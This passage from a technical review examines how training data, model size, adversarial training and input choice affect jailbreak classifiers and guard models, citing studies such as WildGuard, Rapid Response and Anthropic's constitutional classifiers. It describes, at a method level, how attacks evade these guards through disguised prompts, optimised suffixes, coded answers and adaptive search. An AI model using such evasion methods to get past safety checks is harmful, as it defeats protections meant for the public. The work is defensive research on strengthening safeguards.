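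Larger classifiers also generally had fewer false positives on harmless questions. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. When the researchers compared classifiers of different sizes with robustness held at 20%, the larger ones generally flagged fewer questions from both benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the errors come mostly from limited understanding of chemistry, which improves with model size.

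Even so, good training data can outweigh size. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, with classification instructions and up to dozens of labelled examples. More examples generally helped, but it still did not match the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers. The team's improved Haiku classifiers also did better on stored attacks than the Sonnet classifiers from its public red-teaming programme, with far fewer false positives. The improved classifiers also had more data, more transformations, explicit rules for harmless content and better training settings, so this comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

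In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also found that a larger classifier did better on their stored attacks. They compared one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 with one about a third of its size, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They also trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and found that using more than about 25% of the training data did not improve it. A probe learns only a single weight for each activation, so extra data probably stops helping it sooner than it would a fine-tuned language model.

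### Why the output classifier did better on held-out attacks

Anthropic's output classifier, which reads only the response, had higher recall on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones, even though the held-out attacks should have been harder for both of the company's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations.

The researchers held out certain ways of disguising a prompt from the training data. These attacks were new only to the input classifier, because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt. If the guarded model understands an unfamiliar disguise and answers in ordinary English, its answer may look just like the answers in the training data.

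The researchers also suspect that the held-out attacks degraded the guarded model's answers more. Preliminary checks suggested that these attacks were more likely to make the model produce strange or less capable text, which a classifier would be more likely to flag. They did not test this by comparing attacks that degraded answers equally.

This result is therefore poor evidence that the output classifier generalises to new attacks. A proper test would hold out some kinds of response from training, such as answers written in a particular code. The same problem affects any study that defines "new" by how attackers write their prompts but tests a classifier that takes something else as input.

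### Harmless examples raise recall

One of the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues report comes from harmless training data. Adding examples generated from the harmless rules to the fixed pool of ordinary harmless text improved robustness by more than 40%.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful prompts because it lets the developer set a lower threshold for flagging them. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless prompts and will accept only five false positives. If the classifier has never learned that questions about fertiliser or batteries are fine, it may score 40 of these prompts above 0.9. The developer then has to raise the threshold until only five remain above it, and the classifier misses every harmful prompt that scores below the new threshold. Training on harmless chemistry lowers the 40 scores, so the developer can lower the threshold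 and catch more attacks.

The researchers then removed one part of the harmless rules at a time. The classifiers got worse, especially the output classifier, whether the part removed was harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry or ordinary unrelated topics. No single part had the greatest effect on both classifiers. A developer who only collects more attacks would therefore miss a source of robustness. In preliminary work, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics an earlier classifier wrongly blocked, adding rules for them and retraining.

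### Attack examples can make a classifier worse

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated red teaming improved the classifiers in their public red-teaming programme, but they left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers, including those in the experiments above. In preliminary tests, its supposedly harmless prompts were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. The later classifiers were still trained on attacks, because the transformations included jailbreak techniques.

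The team warns that low-quality attack examples may reduce a classifier's performance. It recommends checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training. An attack that fails this check may have lost its original meaning, and labelling it harmful teaches the classifier to flag odd text rather than dangerous requests. Labelling borderline requests harmless is also risky, because it can lower the scores of similar requests that the classifier should block.

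The researchers include this advice in a list of practical tips and say they did not test all of them in controlled experiments. The evidence for this tip is a preliminary result and the decision to leave the data out. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed two goals for future work, which were to improve training data through automated red teaming and to use harmless data that look more like real traffic.

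### What WildGuard loses without each kind of data

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data for an open guard model and the results of removing parts of it. They fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on 86,759 examples. Some prompts were plain requests, and others were adversarial, meaning they disguised the request with jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. About half of the synthetic adversarial prompts were harmless, so the classifier could not succeed by labelling every disguised prompt as harmful.

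The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the F1 scores for classifying prompts after the researchers removed each source of data and retrained the classifier. The shares come from their published item counts. F1 is not measured at a fixed false-positive rate, so a lower score could mean more missed attacks, more false alarms or both.

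| Data removed | Share of training items | F1 on adversarial prompts | F1 on plain prompts | Average F1 on public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.5 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Synthetic adversarial | 47% | 77.1 | 90.7 | 84.6 |
| Synthetic plain | 36% | 85.7 | 93.4 | 83.6 |
| Written by human annotators | 11% | 84.8 | 88.5 | 83.6 |
| From real users | 2% | 84.6 | 92.2 | 83.9 |

Removing the adversarial data lowered the adversarial score by 8.4 points and the plain score by only 1.0. This cut the training set by almost half, but removing the synthetic plain data cut it by more than a third without lowering the adversarial score. The disguised examples therefore could not be replaced by a similar number of plain ones.

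The prompts from real users are even stronger evidence that variety matters. Removing just 1,888 of them cut the score on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, from 70.8 to 60.5. The tens of thousands of synthetic prompts that remained apparently lacked something that real ones have.

Rao and colleagues describe each data source as essential, but their detailed results are mixed. Without the synthetic plain data, the model did slightly better on both halves of their own test set and 4.5 points better on ToxicChat. It did almost 20 points worse on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, which lowered its average score on the public benchmarks. The average doesn't show that the same data can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Differences of a point or so may reflect chance in training.

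Adversarial data mattered much less for judging responses. Removing it lowered the F1 score for responses to adversarial prompts from 68.4 to 67.8, even though WildGuard reads the prompt along with the response. This fits the explanation for Anthropic's output classifier, since a model can still answer a disguised question in plain language.

Rao and colleagues also trained six different base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same data. Their scores on adversarial prompts ranged only from 84.2 to 85.5. Scores varied much more when the same base model was trained on different data. Llama Guard, built on Llama 2, scored 32.6, while Llama 2 trained on WildGuard's data scored 85.5. Llama Guard 2, built on Llama 3, scored 46.1, while Llama 3 trained on WildGuard's data scored 84.2.

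These gaps exaggerate the advantage, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training data and used the same definitions of harm. On public benchmarks, the Llama 2 versions scored 74.4 and 86.0. The difference is still large for models with the same starting point, and much larger than any difference between the six base models. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of model size, since all six models were about equally large.

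Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained than from versions trained further as assistants. They suspect that what the assistant versions had already learned about harm conflicted with the team's narrower definition.

In newer guard models, the effect of removing data depends on what remains. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on guard models for AI agents, compares training on generated data, augmented data and both together. The combination scored best at every model size, but the differences on the developers' own benchmarks were only one or two points. *GuardNet* (2026), on a small detector of jailbreaks and related attacks, reports a larger loss of about 0.16 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after some data sources were dropped. An early version had scored well on familiar data but only 0.46 on an unfamiliar dataset. GuardNet's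 developers changed several things between versions, so this is weaker evidence than a planned experiment. One plausible reason for the difference between the two papers is that SingGuard's two kinds of data overlap, while the sources GuardNet dropped contained attacks found nowhere else in its training set.

### Separating the number of examples from their variety

Adding a new source to a dataset usually makes it both larger and more varied. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 try to separate these two effects.

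*TraceGuard* (2026) most cleanly separates the effect of data variety from that of quantity, although its classifier looks for hidden tampering in a model's written reasoning, not for harmful requests. The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 2,000 pieces of reasoning. For two versions, a single language model wrote all the pieces, and for the third, two language models wrote 1,000 each. All three training sets had the same mix of attacks, topics, labels and lengths.

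The mixed version scored 1.3 to 3.5 points lower than the specialised versions on reasoning from the writers in its training data. It scored 2.5 to 4.0 points higher than the better of the two specialised versions on reasoning from a language model absent from the training data. The number of examples was the same, so the gain came from variety. A test set that resembles the training data could therefore make the more general classifier look worse.

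In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA varied the number of examples instead. They trained guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on random subsets of WildGuard's training data, to which a much larger model had added explanations. Performance rose quickly up to 2,500 examples and levelled off at about 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 examples had an average F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.841 for the one trained on the full set.

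They also trained a model on the same 500 examples for 50 passes, and it came within 3% of the model trained on all the data. They present this as a test of whether training data need to be diverse, but the result is better evidence about quantity, because 500 examples drawn at random from a varied dataset are still varied. A test of variety would compare them with 500 examples of one kind of harm or one style of attack.

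The two teams measured different things, which may explain why Sreedhar and colleagues saw a plateau while Anthropic found that more data kept helping. Sreedhar and colleagues averaged F1 over standard benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.774 on these without any fine-tuning, so it already had most of the ability they measure, and a few thousand examples were enough to add the rest. Anthropic measured recall on disguised attacks with a strict limit on false positives, where rare mistakes matter more. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning guards lose much of their recall when the threshold is tightened, a weakness that standard benchmarks can hide.

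The choice of training examples may matter more than their number. Sreedhar and colleagues identified difficult examples by looking for disagreement between models. When they continued training on these examples, the average score rose from 0.841 to 0.848. The gain is small, but it came after adding more randomly chosen examples had stopped helping.

A more demanding test of variety uses kinds of harm that the classifier has never seen. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built guard models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was missing from the training data. The 85,164 training conversations contained no jailbreaks and no examples of six other problems, such as an AI assistant lying about whether a tool had worked.

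A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B was trained on more than 85,000 examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 90.8% of harmful conversations like those in its training data. It did much worse on harms that looked different, catching 46.3% of jailbreaks, 0.6% of the lies about missing or broken tools, and none of the insecure code.

The researchers then tested whether more varied training data helps a guard model catch a kind of harm missing from that data. For each of the seven problems, they trained one guard model on the original data plus data for the other six. They compared what it caught with everything caught by a group of six guard models, each trained on the original data plus data for one of those six problems. Both approaches benefit if two problems are similar, but only the single model can learn something general from seeing many problems together.

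The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two arrangements performed about the same on most other problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that developers should not rely on variety alone. Data quantity probably had little effect, since the six extra sets added at most about 9,700 conversations.

However, their comparison may understate the benefit of variety. Each of the six separate models had its own threshold, set to a 1% false-positive rate. If the models wrongly flagged different conversations, their combined false-positive rate on familiar harmless conversations could be as high as 6%, compared with 1% for the single model. Matching the single model's rate would have lowered the six models' combined recall and made the single model look better.

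Feng and colleagues also tried to compensate for missing data by flagging anything that looked unfamiliar. They added detectors that measure how improbable a conversation's text is and how far its activations are from those of the training data. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%. But a guard model with the activation detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding only 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data cut that to 7.6% without lowering average recall. So a few examples can have a large effect when they fill a complete gap in the data.

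At least one defence works well without varied attacks in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that adjusts parts of the guarded model and has no separate classifier. The method rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when the training data also included jailbreaks written by people and attacks optimised by software. Training only on the jailbreaks written by people raised the average to 98.32%, but the model also refused a few more harmless requests.

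This result does not transfer easily to guard models. The model that a guard protects has usually had safety training, so a method that works inside it may only need to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. A classifier trained from a base model has to learn what counts as harmful and how people hide it. WildGuard's large drop in performance when trained without adversarial examples is more relevant to such classifiers.

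### Why size helped here but not in the earlier experiments

Anthropic's classifiers consistently benefited from larger size, while Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit for classifiers without adversarial training, possibly because Anthropic's classifiers had seen attacks during training. Larger models may learn more from each adversarial example, and Howe and colleagues did find that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training.

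But training on attacks cannot be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues trained guard models from two families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on data without jailbreaks. In both families, average recall across all their test sets still rose with size. Larger guard models can therefore do better on a mostly unfamiliar test without having seen jailbreaks in training. Because the average includes familiar harms, it doesn't show how much recall on jailbreaks rose.

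The more important difference is probably how the researchers made the test attacks. Anthropic's study and the one by Feng and colleagues each tested all its classifiers on the same stored attacks. Howe and colleagues used each classifier's scores or weights to search for a new attack on each example.

| | Same stored attacks for every size | New attacks optimised against each classifier |
|---|---|---|
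| No jailbreaks or attacked examples in training | Feng and colleagues: average recall rises with size | Howe and colleagues: no consistent benefit from size |
| Attacks in training | Sharma and colleagues: recall rises with size | Howe and colleagues: success falls at every size, and larger models need fewer rounds |

Let $s(x)$ be the harm score that a classifier gives to an input $x$, and $t$ the threshold for blocking. A stored attack $x'$ evades the classifier if

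$$s(x') < t$$

An attacker who can search a whole set $A$ of possible disguises needs only one that works, so the attack succeeds if

$$\min_{x' \in A} s(x') < t$$

A larger model may give higher scores to most disguised requests without raising the lowest score very much. Suppose a small classifier misses one disguise in 100 and a large one misses one in 1,000. On a test with one stored disguise per request, the large classifier makes a tenth as many mistakes. But if an attacker can try 10,000 independent disguises on each request, the chance of finding one that works against the large classifier is $1-0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%, so the attacker would almost always get past either one. Real disguises are not independent, but the example shows how a large gain on stored attacks can disappear when someone searches for new ones.

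The studies also counted different failures. Howe and colleagues excluded examples that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while recall on a stored set includes every miss. A larger model that better understands chemistry, foreign languages or roundabout wording will therefore have higher recall even if it is no better at resisting a deliberate search for mistakes. Anthropic's results on difficult chemistry questions suggest that such understanding improves with size.

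Other differences could contribute. Anthropic's models came from a far more capable model family than the Pythia models, and its task was much more specialised than judging film reviews. Nobody has separated these factors by training safety classifiers of several sizes on the same data and giving attackers equal time to develop new attacks against each. Until someone does, developers have good reason to expect a larger classifier to catch more reused attacks, but much less reason to expect it to withstand an attacker who can study it.

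## Experiments that train guard models on attacks

Training a guard model on attacks makes it much better at catching those attacks and close variants, sometimes while blocking few extra harmless requests. It is less clear whether this training also helps against entirely new kinds of attack, because few studies keep a whole kind of attack out of the training data. Some of the best evidence also comes from training the model that the guard protects to refuse attacks, and a classifier may respond differently to such training.

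### One forbidden topic, several defences

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing defences could stop a chatbot from helping anyone make a bomb. The researchers chose a single topic because it should be easier to defend than every kind of harm at once. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave accurate technical details that went well beyond Wikipedia and would let a middle-school student build a lethal device. People judged the answers because a developer could get a perfect score from an automated judge by using the same judge as the filter.

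In this study, the researchers adversarially trained the guarded model, GPT-3.5, rather than a classifier. They fine-tuned it to refuse a fixed collection of up to about 3,700 attacks. They mixed in ordinary harmless requests, harmless requests in the persuasive style of some jailbreaks, and harmless rewrites of the attacks that changed as few words as possible. The table gives attack success rates for three mixtures.

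| Share of attacks in training data | Stored attacks | Attacks refined by a language model | Attack found by hand | Suffixes found by automated search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% | 2.7% |
| 16% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 4.3% |

Training stopped the stored attacks and the refined ones, which resembled the training data. It was less reliable against the attack found by hand. The researchers graded only ten answers per model for that attack, so the rise from 10% to 60% may be due to chance. Only the last version resisted the suffixes, and the researchers warned that a better-tuned search might still beat it. That version also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the first version did.

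Wang and colleagues used a very strict measure for classifiers. They lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak, then recorded the share of harmless requests it blocked. They considered a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. A fine-tuned classifier with 13 billion parameters blocked no harmless requests when it had to catch the stored attacks, but it blocked about 6% when it had to catch the attack found by hand and 31% for the suffixes. Text written to mislead the classifier about what it should judge raised the figure to 65%. A classifier made by prompting GPT-4o blocked only 0.24% of harmless requests when it had to catch the attack found by hand, but the misleading text broke it completely.

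The researchers also built an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. They gave GPT-4o a checklist and improved the instructions whenever someone found a way past it. In a public challenge, over 3,000 attempts produced six viable attacks. The finished classifier resisted four kinds of attack while blocking 0.12% of harmless requests. Despite the improved instructions, one of the 321 stored attacks consistently got past it. The fine-tuned guards caught that attack, so the researchers suggested fine-tuning their classifier too.

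All the models in this study are now old, but the idea of reading both sides of a conversation is still in use. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier that reads both sides.

### Learning from a single observed attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some attacks will always get through, and asked how well a developer could repair a defence after seeing a few successful attacks. They chose six jailbreak strategies and made a second version of each to represent an attacker's next move. For instance, if a strategy hid requests in one kind of code, its second version used another.

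Their strongest method fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked prompts for three different chatbots:

1. Take one successful attack for each strategy.
2. Have another language model imitate it for many other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the guard on the results and an equal number of harmless WildChat prompts.
4. Set the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

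Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new requests using the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants of those strategies. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, so the guard had not simply become stricter.

With a single real example per strategy and no imitations, the attack success rate averaged 12% across the familiar and unseen versions. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the original examples until both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than extra training. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

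However, an unseen version of a known strategy is much easier to catch than an unknown strategy, and Peng and colleagues did not hold out any of the six strategies completely. Their test of how often the model refuses harmless prompts was also limited, because the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from a version of WildChat filtered for inappropriate content. Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset's style during fine-tuning. The refusal rate could be higher for harmless prompts that look strange, such as a request for help with a coded puzzle.

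*Rapid Poison* reports that production systems, including the safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3, now use rapid response. It also shows that attackers can tamper with a guard's training data when the guard learns from what they send.

### Adding small layers to a finished guard

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added small layers to guard models and trained those instead of fine-tuning the existing weights. They intended the method for guards with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but the two they tested, Llama Guard 2 and 3, both have 8 billion.

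The main addition sits just after the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers $x$. It computes a correction $\Delta(x)$ and adds a scaled version of it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x)$$

The scale $\gamma$ starts at or near zero, so at first the guard behaves almost exactly as before. Training then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ so that the correction counteracts the effect of an attack. Further additions adjust how much weight the guard gives to different tokens and filter out rapid variation in the early layers. Together they add less than 0.1% to the parameter count and about 2% to the running time.

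Lv and colleagues trained the additions on 300 original texts and 300 attacked by adding suffixes, substituting words or rewriting sentences. As printed, the training objective pulls the new verdict on each text towards the original guard's verdict on it. The original guard is usually wrong about attacked texts, so the target for those is presumably its verdict on the text before the attack.

The researchers compared their method with the unmodified guards and with STShield, a detector designed for chat models that they rebuilt for guards. The first three results columns show averages of their published accuracies over 12 attack methods.

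| Guard and dataset | Unmodified, attacked | STShield, attacked | Gamma-Guard, attacked | Gamma-Guard, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 2.8% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 2.0% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, AdvBench | 22.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 5.2% | 69.7% | 95.1% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, XSTest | 14.8% | 68.5% | 84.4% | 94% |
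| Llama Guard 2, AdvBench | 1.0% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 94% |

The unmodified guards scored 100% without an attack, partly because the researchers kept only labels that Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers agreed on. Against that baseline, Gamma-Guard lost six to eight points on ordinary text. For most of the data, accuracy does not show whether the new errors are missed harms or false alarms. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the hardened guards must have missed some there that the original guards caught, even with no attack applied.

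These large gains are little evidence of robustness to new attacks, because the training examples came from the same three datasets as the tests and used the same broad kinds of attack. The researchers also don't report any adaptive attacks on the hardened guards. Even without adaptive attacks, Llama Guard 3 remained weak against sentence rewriting, with accuracy of 66% and 73% on AdvBench under two methods.

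The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, ordinary fine-tuning of the same guards on the same 600 examples. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new layers and how much from training on attacks. One experiment does show that part of the design matters. On BeaverTails, accuracy against five attacks was 58% to 72% when only the embeddings were corrected, and 94% to 98% when token weights in every fifth layer were adjusted as well.

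### Stored attacks and regenerated attacks

The three studies described so far mostly trained on a fixed collection of attacks, even when a language model had enlarged it. Such a collection is easy to reuse but becomes less useful as the guard improves. Suppose the training penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. A stored attack for which $p$ is now 99% adds a penalty of about 0.01. A new attack for which $p$ is only 10% adds 2.3, about 230 times as much. Regenerating attacks against the current guard keeps producing high-penalty examples, which is the purpose of the training loop that Howe and colleagues used on their classifiers.

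Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied this idea to a multilingual guard. A generator rewrites labelled examples in a chosen language, keeping each label the same. The researchers add only the rewrites that the guard misclassifies to its training set, retrain the guard from scratch, and train the generator to produce more rewrites of that kind. In mathematical form, the guard $\theta$ and generator $\phi$ play the game

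$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the guard's average loss on the rewritten texts $\tilde{x}$ with correct labels $y$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the generator for departing from its original way of writing, $p_{\text{ref}}$.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, and that repeated updates reach it for a suitable $\beta$. They interpret the equilibrium as the guard doing its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. This interpretation goes too far because the penalty for straying keeps the generator close to text it would write anyway, and a real attacker has no such limit. The proof also concerns idealised probability distributions, which a small neural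 network can only approximate. Their guard with 0.5 billion parameters beat much larger ones by nearly 10% on English benchmarks, but they measured F1, which does not test resistance to a determined attacker.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, regenerate attacks more directly. They start from Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, and disguise each training prompt repeatedly until the current guard mislabels it or they reach a limit on attempts. They then train the guard on the last disguised version and the plain original, weighted equally. They report that the guard averaged 95.0% recall on nine safety benchmarks and passed nearly all prompts in six harmless datasets. It did better than every rival in their tests, but those rivals also differ in their base models and other training data, so the result doesn't show how much regeneration contributed.

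A direct test would train the same guard twice with equal amounts of data and computation, once on stored attacks and once on regenerated ones. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which studies guards that enforce rules for AI agents, describes a similar comparison. Its main version adds successful new strategies to an archive after each round, while its control version uses the same training procedure with the original archive. The control still generates new requests from the old strategies, so the comparison isolates the value of discovering new strategies, not of generating new examples.

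Repeated rounds of updating a guardrail and an attacker against each other may stop helping quite soon. *FORK* (2026) alternates four updates to a guardrail with four updates to an attacker that reads the guardrail's refusals, and tests every version of the guardrail against every version of the attacker. After the second guardrail update, the average attack success rate was 64.2 percentage points lower than with no guardrail, and the update did not reduce the completion of harmless tasks. Later updates brought no further improvement, and average attack success stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%.

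The attacker still gained 1.6 to 4.7 points against the latest guardrail after each of its own later updates. With only 65 test cases, this is one to three extra successes, too few to show that the attacker was gaining an advantage. The cases also came from the training set. The newest attacker was not always the strongest. For example, the third attacker did best against the first two updated guardrails, and the second attacker did best against the third guardrail. A developer who tests a guard only against the latest attacker could miss weaknesses that an earlier one would find.

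### Training on disturbed activations

Searching for attack text is slow, and the results depend on the search method. Latent-space adversarial training skips the text and disturbs the model's activations directly. In its usual form, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(h+\delta),\,y\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activations, $\delta$ is the most damaging disturbance of size at most $\epsilon$, and $L$ is the penalty for giving the wrong label $y$. The model $f_\theta$ learns to give the right label despite the disturbance. This training may protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. However, some disturbances may not match any possible text, and a real attack may change the activations by more than $\epsilon$. Gamma-Guard also changes activations, but it doesn't use this method because it learned from attacked text.

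*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) gives some evidence that the approach can generalise. The method trains on simulated activations of a jailbroken model, without real jailbreaks. It improved resistance to six kinds of attack, including optimised text and long templates. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more often, but still much less often than against the undefended model. However, the method protects the main model rather than a separate guard. A guard trained this way would also need to be tested for false positives, since resisting disturbances can mean ignoring small differences in wording that separate a harmful request from a harmless one.

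### Whether guards learn harm or disguise

The most serious objection to training on attacks is that a guard model may learn what attacks look like without learning what makes them harmful. If every disguised prompt in its training data is harmful and every harmless prompt is plain, the guard can get all the labels right by detecting disguise. It will then miss harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and block harmless ones that look suspicious.

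*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how AI agents trained to resist malicious instructions can learn to rely on superficial features of attacks. In the training data, attacks often contain certain phrases, appear at the end of the input and involve security-related tasks. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. If the training data has equal numbers of each, about 98% of prompts with the phrase are attacks, so a model can learn to rely on the phrase alone. But if only one in 1,000 real prompts is an attack, only about 6% of prompts with the phrase are attacks. Most of the prompts the model blocks will then be harmless, and attackers can evade it by leaving the phrase out.

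Public datasets make such shortcuts easy to learn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 17 datasets to test classifiers on sources missing from their training data. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could label all eleven perfectly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, and a random split between training and test data would not reveal this.

Results from released guards also support the objection, though less directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B caught 91.0% of harmful prompts from public sources but only 33.8% of newly written ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged harmful prompts more often after the prompts were disguised. Disguise should make harm harder to detect, so these guards were probably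 reacting to the disguise itself.

The comparison of methods by Peng and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. One of their defences used text patterns, which match only the surface of an attack. With one example per strategy, it cut the success of familiar attacks by more than a factor of 15, but it did much worse on unseen versions. The fine-tuned guard, trained on the same attacks, declined much less. It must have learned something broader than fixed strings, although it could still have learned only what jailbreak prompts generally look like.

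Two results suggest that training on one kind of attack can help against others. ExpGuard was retrained with 270 extra jailbreaks, all from one generator, and tested on that generator and three other attack methods. It outperformed every other guard in the comparison, but those guards had different training data throughout, so ExpGuard's own improvement is a fairer measure of the effect of the 270 examples. *AttentionSwitch* provides a cleaner comparison because only the harmful training examples varied. The model rejected 97.18% of attacks on average when trained only on attacks optimised by software, slightly more than when trained on three kinds. However, this defence also works inside the guarded model.

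Developers can make the shortcut of flagging unusual text less useful by disguising harmless prompts as well. WildGuard's developers did this with stored data, while Qi and colleagues create new disguises in every round, using the same attacker for harmful and harmless prompts. Their guard performed best on two benchmarks of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, which suggests that it had not simply learned to flag unusual text.

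Training a guard on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests does not guarantee that it will detect harm in a new disguise. Wang and colleagues included harmless rewrites of their attacks, but their models still failed on the attack found by hand. Qi and colleagues found that models hardened by two earlier training loops remained highly vulnerable to a different automated attacker. To show that a guard has learned to recognise harm, researchers would have to keep an entire kind of disguise out of training, apply it to harmful and harmless requests, and measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

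## Experiments on what the classifier reads

Developers can make disguise less useful to an attacker by training the classifier on more disguises or by having it read something the disguise may not affect. An attacker writes the prompt but has much less control over the guarded model's response, and even less over its internal activations. In experiments at Anthropic and Google, classifiers became much more robust or much cheaper to run when researchers changed what the classifier read, although several of the experiments changed other things too.

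### Adding classifiers one at a time

Sharma and colleagues tested four set-ups on a random 10% of the prompts that human attackers had sent to their first system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half as much detail as one from a model with no safety training.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
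| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The starting success rate is low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions so that they were no longer harmful, so the proportional reductions are more informative than the rates. The input classifier eliminated about six in seven of the successful attacks on the safety-trained model, and the output classifier eliminated three quarters of the rest.

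A later test of the chemical-weapons classifiers used only prompts that had gotten a harmful answer from a model without safety training. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a safety-trained model, and less than 5% of the time once it had input and output classifiers. The success rate without classifiers was six times as high as in the earlier test, but in both tests the classifiers cut successes by well over 90%.

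The component test can't show whether reading prompts or reading responses works better, because no set-up used an output classifier alone. The set-ups also had different false-positive rates, since adding a second classifier can only increase the number of harmless conversations blocked. With both classifiers, this system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version, which these attackers had not targeted, refused about 1.74% and had a lower attack success rate on the same prompts, so low attack success on stored prompts does not require such strict thresholds.

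The input and output classifiers each partly compensate for what the other cannot read. An output classifier that never sees the prompt may miss an answer written in a code that the prompt set up. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

### Stopping an answer partway

A chatbot displays its answer while still writing it, which is why Anthropic's output classifier makes a prediction after every token. Training compares all of these predictions with a single label for the whole response. If $\sigma(z_t)$ is the score at token $t$, the prediction used in training is

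$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k\le t}\sigma(z_k)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first each token's score counts separately, which keeps learning stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

To check whether the output classifier cuts responses off early enough, Sharma and colleagues collected 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them. When the output classifier blocked a response, the researchers cut it at the token that crossed the threshold and had a language model judge whether the visible part was already harmful. The model judged 117 of these partial responses harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

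The 1.17% figure makes the output classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier stopped before the user could see any response. If the output classifier had stopped 2,000 responses by itself, for example, the 117 it stopped too late would be almost 6% of them. Across the whole system, at most about 4.5% of attempts left a user with harmful text, counting the 3.3% never blocked and the 1.17% blocked too late.

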